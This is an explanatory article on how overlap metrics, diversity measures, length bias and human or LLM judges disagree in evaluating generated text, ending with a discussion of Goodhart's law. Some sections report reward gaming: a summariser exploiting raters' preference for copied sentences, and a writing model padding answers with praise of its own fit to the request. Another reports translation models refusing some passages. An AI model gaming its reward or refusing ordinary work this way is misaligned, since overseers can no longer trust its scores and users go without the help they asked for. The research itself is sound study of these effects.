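Wang and Chan studied diversity across outputs more directly by having each model write ten captions for each of 5,000 COCO images. They measured accuracy with CIDEr, an overlap metric that gives more weight to rarer n-grams, and diversity by how much the ten captions differed. Most of the leading models combined high accuracy with low diversity. Sampling words at random from a model's probabilities brought diversity close to the human level, but accuracy was poor. Most models relied on about 2,000 common words. People used the largest vocabulary, even though the comparison included only half as many human captions as captions from each model. Training some of the models to raise CIDEr directly narrowed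 their vocabulary further.

### Diverse translation

Shen and colleagues measured both the variety and the BLEU scores of translations. For English–German, they used 500 sentences with ten human translations each, and for Chinese–English, they used a test set with three human translations per sentence. Each method produced the same number of translations per sentence as the humans did. In the table, a lower Pairwise-BLEU means more varied translations.

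| Source of translations | English–German Pairwise-BLEU | English–German BLEU | Chinese–English Pairwise-BLEU | Chinese–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 73.0 | 69.9 | 83.4 | 33.9 |
| Diverse beam search | 53.7 | 60.0 | 66.5 | 31.6 |
| Mixture model | 50.2 | 63.8 | 51.6 | 31.9 |
| Random sampling | 24.1 | 37.8 | 48.2 | 19.5 |
| People | 35.5 | 69.6 | 25.3 | 38.0 |

Beam search, which looks for the most probable translation, produces translations that are nearly identical to each other and has the highest BLEU of the machine methods. Diverse beam search discourages repeating words across translations. The mixture model learns several translation styles, such as using past or present tense or writing "per cent" or "%", and produces one translation in each.

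All three ways of adding variety lowered BLEU, but by very different amounts. In Chinese–English translation, the mixture model and random sampling were about equally varied, yet their BLEU scores were more than 12 points apart, so variety alone can't explain the difference. Random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely word that is wrong, whereas the mixture model picks the most likely word within each style.

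The human translations were far more varied than the output of beam search, but they scored about the same on English–German and four points higher on Chinese–English. The linearity argument compares ways of choosing among one fixed set of answers, so these results don't contradict it. Human translators can have better answers to choose from, which can outweigh the points lost to variety. English–German also had nine references for each translation, so an unusual wording had more chances to match.

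### Temperature sweeps

In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) used temperature to settle a dispute about whether GANs write better sentences than ordinary language models. Several papers had reported that they do, but most had measured only quality. A system that repeats one good sentence would get a perfect BLEU score on such a test.

The systems wrote news sentences without any input, so the researchers calculated BLEU against a whole collection of real news sentences. They used BLEU-5, which counts matching runs of up to five words.

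| Text | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real news sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary language model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

LeakGAN and the ordinary model both scored higher than real news and were more repetitive. Comparing two systems at one setting each is often inconclusive, because one may have better quality and the other more variety. Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity for each system, so they could compare quality at the same level of diversity. On the news data, the ordinary language model beat the GANs across the whole range. The GANs' earlier advantage had come largely from reduced variety, which can also be achieved by lowering the temperature.

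In the sample texts, the model wrote the same sentence every time at temperature 0. At 0.7 its sentences were good and reasonably varied, at 1.0 they were grammatical but often incoherent, and at 2.0 they were ungrammatical.

The researchers also found that at a temperature of about 0.95, the model had the same BLEU score as real news. Its sentences were sometimes grammatical but made little sense overall. The model had matched the score of good, varied writing with a mixture of common phrases and mistakes. To get consistently good sentences, the researchers had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was about twice that of real news.

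### When variety and scores rise together

Adding variety can raise BLEU if a system's usual answers are poor. The 2015 paper that defined distinct-n studied chatbots that gave bland replies to almost anything. On film dialogue, four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the standard model's output. The paper's alternative method favoured replies specific to the message, which raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74 and distinct-1 from 0.0056 to 0.0184. On Twitter conversations, a related method raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and more than doubled distinct-1.

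This is consistent with the linearity argument, which concerns several answers to the same input. A system that gives the same reply to many inputs isn't choosing the best-scoring answer for each. Some of the gain may have come from tuning, since the researchers set the new methods' weights to maximise BLEU. On the Twitter data, an older phrase-based system had a higher distinct-1 than either neural model but a lower BLEU score (3.60).

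*Sequence to Sequence Mixture Model for Diverse Machine Translation* (2018) reports that a model with four components improved both BLEU and diversity.

### Work on large language models since 2025

Large language models write much better than the systems in these studies, but researchers still struggle to get answers from them that differ in more than wording. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intent Factored Generation* that raising the temperature mostly changes an answer's phrasing, and that the text often becomes incoherent before its ideas change much. Changes in phrasing lower overlap scores, so a higher temperature can reduce BLEU without adding many new ideas.

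Ahmed and colleagues' method generates text in two steps. The model first writes a short plan, such as a few keywords, at a high temperature, which makes the ideas more varied. It then writes the full answer from that plan at a lower temperature, which keeps the sentences coherent. In one test, models wrote comments on 100 news articles. Ahmed and colleagues grouped comments that meant the same thing and measured diversity by how evenly the comments were spread over the groups. At high levels of diversity, the two-step method produced more coherent comments than ordinary sampling.

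The coding results show the effect of scoring outputs together. Ahmed and colleagues gave a Qwen model 182 programming problems:

| Method | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with at least 1 of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 34 (18.7%) | 48 (26.4%) |
| Two-step method | 30 (16.5%) | 55 (30.2%) |

The two-step method did slightly worse when only one attempt counted and better when any of ten attempts could succeed. Tests decide whether a program is correct, so an unusual solution isn't penalized for its wording. This matches the three-wordings example, where variety lowered the score for one answer and raised it for the better of two. The study supports the reasoning about single and multiple answers, but it didn't measure BLEU or ROUGE, so it doesn't show how much variety would lower an overlap score.

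*Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation* (Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove, 2026) compares BLEU with lexical diversity. Four models translated 1,000 sentences each of news, poetry and literature from English into Dutch. The table gives the results for literature. Lexical diversity is measured with MTLD, where a higher score means more varied vocabulary.

| Translation | BLEU | MTLD |
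|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.5 | 127.6 |
| Jamba 1.5 | 27.8 | 127.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.6 | 132.5 |
| mBART | 22.0 | 117.0 |
| Human text | – | 131.4 |

DeepSeek R1 had the most varied vocabulary but came third on BLEU, perhaps simply because its literary translations were somewhat worse. It also came third on BLEURT and COMET, which use neural networks instead of counting matching words. mBART, the oldest type of model in the comparison, came last on both BLEU and diversity. Differences in ability between models can easily hide any effect of variety, so comparing unlike systems is a poor way to measure that effect.

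Comparing temperatures across different models presents the same difficulty. GPT-4o had the highest BLEU in all three domains even though it ran at the highest temperature, 1.0, compared with 0.6 for DeepSeek R1 and 0 for Jamba. To isolate the effect of temperature, an evaluator has to vary it within one model, as Caccia and colleagues did.

### Diversity measures also depend on length

As a text gets longer, its number of distinct words grows more slowly than its total number of words. If doubling a text's length adds 60% more distinct words, the share of distinct words falls by a fifth, for example from 0.50 to 0.40. This drop happens even when the writer's style is no more repetitive.

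Distinct-n has this problem because it divides by the total number of words. The 2015 paper introduced that division to avoid favouring long sentences, but it favours short ones instead. A rise in distinct-n may therefore partly reflect shorter outputs. If outputs become longer, distinct-n can stay level or fall even though the system uses a richer vocabulary than before.

Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (*A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, 2025) tested how strongly length affects several measures. Seven language models each wrote 12,000 video scripts. One model's average script length varied between about 200 and 400 words when only the number of formatting instructions changed. The shortest scripts had the highest share of distinct words.

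The researchers then took groups of ten scripts on the same topic and checked whether the script that scored as most diverse on a given measure was among the shortest quarter. If length had no influence, this would happen in roughly 20% to 30% of groups. With compression ratio, which counts text as repetitive if a computer can compress it easily, it happened in 67% of groups for OLMo-2 13B, 44% for Phi-3 medium and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. These results came from the first 128 words of each script, so cutting the texts to a common length had not removed the bias.

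Deshpande and colleagues propose a measure that includes a target length:

adjusted diversity = different words / (L + |L − target|)

where L is the length of the text. This lowers the score of texts that are much shorter or longer than the target. But the choice of target largely determines which lengths do well. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measure's correlation with length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, 0.03 with 275 and 0.91 with 400. It is useful when a task has a natural length, and less so when nobody knows how long a good answer should be.

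Measures that compare outputs with each other, such as Self-BLEU, can have the opposite bias. Deshpande and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer texts appeared more similar to each other, presumably because they have more chances to share words. Longer answers could therefore raise Self-BLEU even if their content differs as much as before.

### Errors and valid rewordings

Raising the temperature adds mistakes as well as synonyms, and an overlap metric counts both as missing matches. In Wang and Chan's football caption example, "Some guys are playing football on a grassy ground" is a fair rewording of the reference, while "a group of people are watching TV" is wrong. Each shares one run of five words with the reference. Wang and Chan report a BLEU score of 0.317 for both, and the standard formula gives 0.32 and 0.30. The wrong caption has the higher ROUGE score, 0.553 compared with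 0.489.

Serious errors can also have little effect on BLEU. When Caglayan and colleagues replaced every "woman" with "man" in a set of human captions, BLEU fell only from about 20.0 to 19.6. Replacing every "a" with a meaningless token reduced it to 9.2, because "a" is so common. Most readers would object more to the first change.

Adding a diversity measure doesn't solve this, because mistakes also make outputs differ from one another. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trained a simple model that chooses each word based only on the previous four. Its BLEU-5 score was 20.67, almost the same as the 20.73 of real news sentences, and its Self-BLEU was slightly lower, 19.73 against 20.73. By these two measures its text was as good as real text and a little more varied, but its sentences were very poor.

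Scores for human captions give a rough idea of how much variety alone might lower BLEU scores. On Flickr30k, the second image dataset Dai and colleagues used, BLEU-4 was 0.305 for the standard model, 0.185 for people and 0.088 for the GAN. People also vary their wording, so variety probably doesn't fully explain the GAN's much lower score. Dai and colleagues found that many of the GAN's failures were incorrect details, such as the colour of a hat or the number of people in a picture. They suggest that the emphasis on diversity may have led the model to add details it couldn't reliably get right.

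## Do people prefer the texts that score lower?

In some experiments, people prefer the lower-scoring texts by a wide margin. But raters have biases, such as favouring longer answers, so the text most people choose isn't always better.

### GPT-3's news summaries

The clearest case dates from 2022, when instruction-following language models began to compete with systems trained for a single task. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared three summarisers in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. BRIO, a leading single-task system, was trained on news articles paired with reference summaries. GPT-3 received only an instruction to summarise the article in a given number of sentences. T0 also followed instructions, but its training data included several standard summarisation datasets.

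The researchers collected 100 articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, all published in 2022, because GPT-3 might have been trained on older ones. They prompted GPT-3 for three sentences on each CNN article and one on each BBC article, to match the usual length of each source's reference summaries. Three annotators read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The instructions asked them to choose the summaries they would like to see while browsing the web, and didn't define quality. The table shows how often a majority of annotators picked each system.

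| System | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

GPT-3's lead was statistically significant for both sources, but annotators often disagreed. The three annotators unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one chose the runner-up for more than 60%.

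BLEU and ROUGE favoured BRIO. To calculate them, Goyal and colleagues needed articles with references, so they took 500 from the test set of each standard dataset:

| Dataset | GPT-3 ROUGE-L | BRIO ROUGE-L | GPT-3 BLEU | BRIO BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 24.7 | 31.4 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Daily Mail | 28.1 | 39.2 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| XSum (BBC) | 20.6 | 41.0 | 2.2 | 10.6 |

The ROUGE-L gap is almost 7 points on CNN and more than 20 on XSum. Researchers already distrusted small differences in ROUGE, but many trusted a gap of 5 points or more to predict what people would prefer.

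BRIO had learned to imitate these references, some of which are odd examples of summaries. The CNN references are bullet points that the website published beside its articles. Each XSum reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the model receives only the rest of the article. A high score on XSum therefore partly reflects skill at reconstructing a missing first sentence. Results on a fourth dataset, Newsroom, also suggest that familiarity with the references matters. Newsroom was the only one of the four that T0 had not trained on, and the only one where GPT-3 scored higher than T0 (22.2 against 21.4 on ROUGE-L).

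The BBC comparison was somewhat unfair to BRIO. BRIO had been trained on articles without their first sentence, so it produced very poor output for about 30% of the complete articles, and the researchers had to replace those summaries by hand. One of their methods was to delete the first sentence and try again, which often led to factual errors. When annotators ranked BRIO last, they often cited misleading or incorrect information in its summaries.

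### Length in the GPT-3 comparison

GPT-3 wrote the number of sentences it was asked for, but they were longer than BRIO's. On CNN, GPT-3 averaged 23.4 words per sentence and BRIO averaged 15.8, which works out to about 68 words per summary for GPT-3 and 58 for BRIO. Reference summaries in the CNN test set average 46 words.

From these lengths, we can roughly estimate how much of the gap in overlap scores came from length. On CNN, BRIO's ROUGE-1 F1 was 0.385 and GPT-3's was 0.319. The formula F1 = 2m / (c + r) implies that BRIO matched about 20 words of a typical reference and GPT-3 about 18, even though GPT-3 wrote roughly ten words more. If GPT-3 had matched 20 words at its own length, its F1 would have been about 0.353. Extra length therefore accounts for about half of the gap, and different wording or content accounts for the rest. By the same calculation, length accounts for about a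 third of the gap on XSum. Both estimates treat the averages as if they described one typical summary, and both combine lengths from the 2022 articles with scores from the older test sets.

Length might also have influenced the annotators. In an appendix, Goyal and colleagues calculated the differences in length and votes between GPT-3's summary of each article and the runner-up's. The correlation between the two differences was 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. They concluded that length alone could not explain the preference for GPT-3. GPT-3's summaries seemed to them slightly wordier but easier to read.

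The low correlations are good evidence that annotators weren't simply picking the longest text, but weaker evidence that length made no difference. The correlation measures whether GPT-3 won more votes when its summary was longer by a wider margin. If its summaries were nearly always longer by a similar amount, length could have given them a steady advantage that the correlation would miss. On CNN, annotators did give the shortness of T0's summaries, which averaged about 40 words, as one of the main reasons for ranking it last.

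The comparison was also weak because the preferences and the overlap scores came from different articles. Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023) filled this gap in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*. They asked three annotators to rate the same systems' summaries of 100 of the 500 CNN test articles, from 1 to 5, on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

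| System | Average human rating | Relevance rating | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.80 | 4.65 | 22.1 |
| BRIO | 4.65 | 4.48 | 28.2 |
| T0 | 4.27 | 3.68 | 26.6 |

People again rated GPT-3's summaries highest, and those summaries again had the lowest ROUGE-L score. GPT-3 led BRIO by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale, which supports a modest preference at most. People preferred GPT-3 more clearly over T0, rating T0's summaries about half a point lower overall and almost a full point lower for relevance, even though T0's ROUGE-L score was 4.5 points higher.

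### When raters reward copying

An earlier experiment produced a similar reversal, but the raters were partly responsible for it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four summaries and collected 60,000 choices for each of two datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and posts from Reddit. They trained a reward model to predict the choices, then trained the language model GPT-2 to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

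The table compares this preference-trained model with four alternatives. The last two columns give the share of about 1,000 articles or posts on which most raters chose the preference-trained model over the alternative.

| Summary | ROUGE-1, CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-1, Reddit | Preference-trained model wins, CNN/Daily Mail | Preference-trained model wins, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained model | 37.4 | 16.8 | – | – |
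| Model trained on references | 39.5 | 17.5 | 80% | 97% |
| Model trained on both | 40.1 | 18.4 | 74% | 80% |
| First three sentences | 40.4 | 17.4 | 40% | 45% |
| Human reference | – | – | 84% | 96% |

Raters strongly preferred the preference-trained model to two models with higher ROUGE scores. They also preferred it to human-written summaries, which made the researchers suspicious. The researchers examined its output and found that it copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail and 71% on Reddit.

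Some of the preference was reasonable, because copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset. For the preference-trained model, 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries were accurate. For the model trained on references, which had the higher ROUGE score, the figures were 19 and 8. That model paraphrased more, but it often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences incorrectly.

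Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters, who preferred copied sentences to human summaries, had not been judging quality as intended. The researchers didn't think accuracy explained the preference. They had told raters to mark down inaccuracy and repetition but had given no instruction about copying. Raters can check for copying quickly, so those who mainly did that could work faster. The final comparisons could not reveal the problem on their own, because the same labelling company supplied the raters for both training and evaluation. A model that had learned the raters' shortcuts would do well with them.

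Copying doesn't explain the lower ROUGE scores. The first three sentences of an article are also copied text, and they scored higher than the preference-trained model on both datasets. Raters preferred them too, so the ROUGE ranking matched the raters' preference in that comparison.

### Preferred answers and typical answers

A reference is a sample of what people write, which can differ from what they would prefer to read, even when all the writers and readers are human. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, using questions from Reddit and Stack Exchange that several people had answered and others had voted on.

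They trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, on the answers. In one version every answer to a question counted equally. In others, popular answers counted for more. If s<sub>i</sub> is the popularity of answer i compared with the other answers to the same question, its weight was

w<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>λs<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>λs<sub>j</sub></sup>

When λ is 0, all the weights are equal. When λ is 1, an answer one standard deviation above the average counts 2.7 times as much as an average one. A negative λ gives unpopular answers more weight.

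The researchers then measured the probability that each trained model assigned to human answers it had not seen. In all four combinations of model and website, setting λ to 1 made these answers less probable than equal weighting did. Favouring unpopular answers during training also made the unseen answers less probable, as did randomly shuffling the weights among the training answers in all 40 trials. Any uneven weighting draws the model away from the full range of what people write, and popularity only determines the direction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, also made the unseen answers less probable.

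Training on preferences doesn't necessarily lower BLEU and ROUGE, and the study measured neither. In the earlier example with three valid wordings, the system that always used the most common one matched references most often, although it gave the other two no probability. Training can therefore raise overlap if it concentrates on typical answers, but it should lower overlap if it favors answers unlike those most people write.

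Preferred answers in this study were longer on average than rejected ones, which could lower scores once a model's answers are longer than the references. Results for the models' own output were mixed. When a model had first been trained on the human answers, DPO moved its output further from human answers in all four combinations, as measured by a general-purpose text-similarity model. When DPO was applied to an ordinary chat model instead, the output moved closer in three of the four.

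A reference is an even weaker guide in conversation, because people can reply to the same remark in many ways. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) gives an example in which the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year." A reply that only changes "Yes" to "No" still scores 89 out of 100 on BLEU. In a second example, the reference is "I enjoy visiting Disney World annually", and a natural reply, "Yeah, we go there every year — it's my favorite trip", scores 3 on BLEU and 0 on ROUGE-L.

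Zhang and Traum also compared overlap metrics with ratings on 20 dialogues. Two people and two LLM judges rated replies from two systems that play characters with short biographies. One system, LAPDOG, also retrieves stories to make its character more detailed. The table shows the average correlation between each rater's scores and the overlap metrics.

| Rater | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
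| Person 1 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Person 2 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| ChatGPT o1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The two people's ratings correlated at 0.60 for LAPDOG's replies and 0.49 for the simpler system's. Overlap scores predicted a person's rating far less well than the other person's rating did. With only 20 dialogues, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so a weak positive relationship between overlap and ratings remains possible. These results also don't show that people preferred low-scoring replies. BLEU and ROUGE-L both ranked LAPDOG below the simpler system, and so did the raters on average, although the difference in ratings was not statistically significant.

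### Do raters favour length itself?

All these comparisons test the metric against human or LLM judgements. If the judges favour length regardless of content, their ratings of long texts will differ from the ROUGE scores even when the scores are accurate.

People tend to choose longer answers. Sun and colleagues found that ratings of informativeness rose with the length of a summary. Yuan and colleagues examined three large preference datasets and found that the length difference alone predicted which of two answers people preferred about 61%, 59% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 67% figure came from the dataset in which people had written all the answers. These results don't prove that people are biased toward length, because a longer answer often contains more useful information.

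Some studies find a stronger association between length and preference in LLM judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles. When the systems had no length limit, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that in medical question answering, doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher. This estimate compares answers to the same question from the same judge and adjusts for which model wrote each one. In medical conversations, the improvement reached three places.

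Neither figure separates length from thoroughness. Pairs that people consider equally good help separate the two. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, includes many such ties. When human annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than the human annotators did, but Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about 2 points less.

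An experiment that changes only the length gives the most direct evidence. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used two altered versions of an answer, a longer one in which most of the extra text was filler and a shorter one with content missing. A judge that responds only to length and one that responds only to quality should both prefer the original to the shortened answer. The first should also prefer the padded answer to the original, while the second should prefer the original or be indifferent.

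Three of the judges favoured padding, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. They also identified the complete answer in 88% to 100% of comparisons with a shortened one, so they were responding to content as well as length. Claude's bias score was −0.12, so it tended to rate padding lower, and it identified the complete answer 96% of the time.

Reward models can be biased in either direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five of them preferred correct solutions to incorrect ones on school mathematics problems. To create verbose solutions, the researchers asked for rewrites that were two to three times as long and kept the same answer.

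| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution is concise | Accuracy when the correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise. The other four made more mistakes when it was verbose, so they would have undervalued some good long answers. Length can also have almost no effect on scores. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (January 2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between an answer's length and an LLM judge's score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of models trained for the task, but the extra length didn't raise their scores.

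AlpacaEval tests how well chat models follow instructions by asking an LLM judge whether it prefers a model's answer to one from a fixed baseline model. Developers could raise their win rate by making answers longer, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for length. The method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers (*RainbowPO*, 2024). Evaluators can then estimate how often the model would win if the answers were equally long.

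The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge had given length more weight than users did, but it doesn't show that users gave length the right weight. The correction also didn't completely remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the instructions about length changed. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model that has to write less may leave out something useful.

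### Translations with commentary

Human evaluators don't always reward extra text. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined translations by eight language models for eight language pairs in an annual machine translation competition. Some models refused to translate certain passages and explained why. Others offered several translations or added notes about their choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro did this most, while GPT-4 and Aya 23 almost never did.

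The researchers scored the systems twice, first on all the passages and then without any passage that had drawn a verbose response from at least one model. They used MetricX-23, a neural network that estimates translation errors, and a human evaluation in which annotators mark each error and assign it a penalty. Lower scores are better on both. These are the results for German:

| System | Human error score, all passages | Human error score, verbose passages removed | MetricX-23, all passages | MetricX-23, verbose passages removed |
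|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.20 | 1.36 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.28 | 1.56 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.44 |

GPT-4's scores hardly changed, so the passages the researchers removed were probably not much harder to translate than the rest. Gemini and Claude improved considerably on the human measure and joined GPT-4 in the top group. Gemini was in MetricX-23's top group for two of the eight language pairs before the removal and six afterwards, although the researchers removed fewer than 13% of the passages.

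Briakou and colleagues regard these penalties as unfair to verbose models, but the argument is stronger for alternative translations than for refusals. A refusal leaves the user without a translation, so a poor score seems right unless the model had a good reason to refuse. Models mostly offered alternative translations for short passages with too little context to settle the meaning, and a chatbot user might find them helpful. Annotators working with a scheme designed for single translations had no consistent way to treat alternatives. They marked verbose responses as additions, omissions or failures to translate, with penalties from 5 to 25.

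The study didn't calculate BLEU, but the formula suggests that BLEU would also penalise commentary heavily. BLEU pools its counts across passages, so 100 words of commentary on a five-word passage would count as much towards precision as 20 passages of that length. When only one translation is needed, both the human penalty and a lower BLEU score would be justified. The researchers found that simply asking for only the translation worked quite well, which suggests that much of the problem lay in the instructions.

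### Telling the three kinds of case apart

When an overlap metric and a judge disagree, finding out which is wrong takes more evidence about the text, such as a check of its facts or a comparison at equal length.

The evidence against the metric is strongest where people chose a text for a good reason that word overlap doesn't measure. ROUGE-L scored T0's CNN summaries above GPT-3's, although annotators complained that T0 missed key points and included irrelevant details. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, ROUGE favoured a model whose Reddit summaries were accurate in only 8 of 30 cases. The "Yes" and "No" replies about Disney World show the same fault.

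The judges were wrong to prefer padded answers, since the padding didn't improve the content. Ziegler and colleagues' raters were also partly wrong, because they rightly valued accuracy but seem to have used copying as a shortcut for judging it.

Sometimes the text gets worse while a judge's score goes up. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same language model for creative writing twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model gave each text a single score, and the other compared texts in pairs after writing a critique. The model trained with single scores wrote responses 45% longer on average. About 22% of its text was redundant explanation, such as praise for how well the response met the user's request, compared with 4% for the other model. This redundant text accounted for more than half of the difference in length.

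The researchers also saw some of the wordier model's responses turn into gibberish during training. That model still scored 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, ahead of the other model's 8.29. On the team's own test, which used a scoring model trained on human annotations, it scored 2.83 and the other model scored 3.84. The team built both the training method and that second test, but the gibberish is hard to explain as a difference in taste. A low score from an overlap metric would have been justified for this model.

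Many long answers mix useful additions with padding, as in the responses that Poddar and colleagues annotated. An unmatched word of either kind lowers ROUGE-1 F1 by the same amount, so a long answer can lose points for material that readers want as well as for padding.

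## In what sense is this Goodhart's law?

These score drops are often not examples of Goodhart's law in the strict sense. The law describes what happens to a measure once someone tries to raise or lower it, and nobody had tuned GPT-3's summaries to ROUGE when they scored badly on it. People also usually invoke the law when a score rises without quality improving, whereas longer or more varied text can score lower while its quality stays the same or improves.

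The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975 in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that any regularity economists observe in their data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

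Both versions require someone to act on the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) includes this requirement in its definition, under which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Selection counts as optimisation, so a team is optimising for BLEU even if it only keeps whichever of its systems has the highest BLEU score.

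### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a translation system and keeps the one with the highest BLEU. Each version's score is

score = quality + noise

where the noise includes lucky matches between the system's synonyms and the translator's. The winner probably has high quality, but it probably also had good luck. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a version that scores 2 points above the average is, on average, only 1 point's worth better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and argue that no inexact measure can avoid it.

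The harm depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, quality falls as the score rises among the top scorers. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection has some force, because with normal noise the relationship between score and quality doesn't collapse. A given score predicts the same quality after selection as before, and a team that knows how noisy its metric is can discount the winner's lead.

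Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. *Newsroom* (2018) tested a program that extracted text from each article so as to maximise n-gram overlap. People rated its summaries below those of most other systems. Among ordinary summaries, more shared phrases may well mean more of the right content, but that relationship need not hold at the maximum. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

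Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Translations that stop early lose content and incur BLEU's brevity penalty, so among short outputs, longer ones tend to be better. Padding removes the penalty without restoring the content, which is why useless words could raise the BLEU-style score in the earlier example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with reward models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting for those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

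Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. The organisers of a translation competition want good translations, while the entrants want to win. If the organisers rank entries by BLEU, entrants have a reason to tune their systems to BLEU. This isn't cheating, but it can distort the ranking, which then partly reflects how well entrants tuned their systems to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to a story from colonial India, in which people supposedly bred cobras to collect the British reward for dead ones.

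### Three explanations for a misleading score

When a score and human judgement disagree, pressure on the score is only one possible reason. Each explanation predicts a different observation:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The metric was only loosely tied to quality from the start | Scores predict ratings poorly even for ordinary systems that nobody has optimised for the metric |
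| The outputs left the range in which researchers had validated the metric | Scores predict ratings well for the older kind of output but poorly for the new kind, although nobody used the score to produce or choose the new outputs |
| Someone pushed a system to raise the metric | As training or selection on the score increases, the score keeps rising while independent ratings level off or fall |

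A fall in scores is Goodhart's law in the strict sense only if systems were being optimised for the score. A metric that tracks quality loosely is noisy, as in regressional Goodhart, but that variant also requires selecting outputs or systems by their scores. Outputs can also become unlike those the metric was tested on, as in extremal Goodhart, because their developers wanted something other than a high score. Reducing the optimisation helps only if there was some to begin with.

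### A loose link from the start

BLEU places few limits on word order. Cutting a translation between two neighbouring words loses no match if their bigram occurs in no reference, and the pieces can then go in any order. A translation of k words with b matching bigrams has k − b such pieces, so it has at least (k − b)! arrangements that score no lower. The 18-token sentence about the flight to Miami has 10 matching bigrams, which gives 8!, or 40,320, arrangements. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken". Callison-Burch and colleagues found that some translations by one system had more than 10<sup>73</sup> arrangements.

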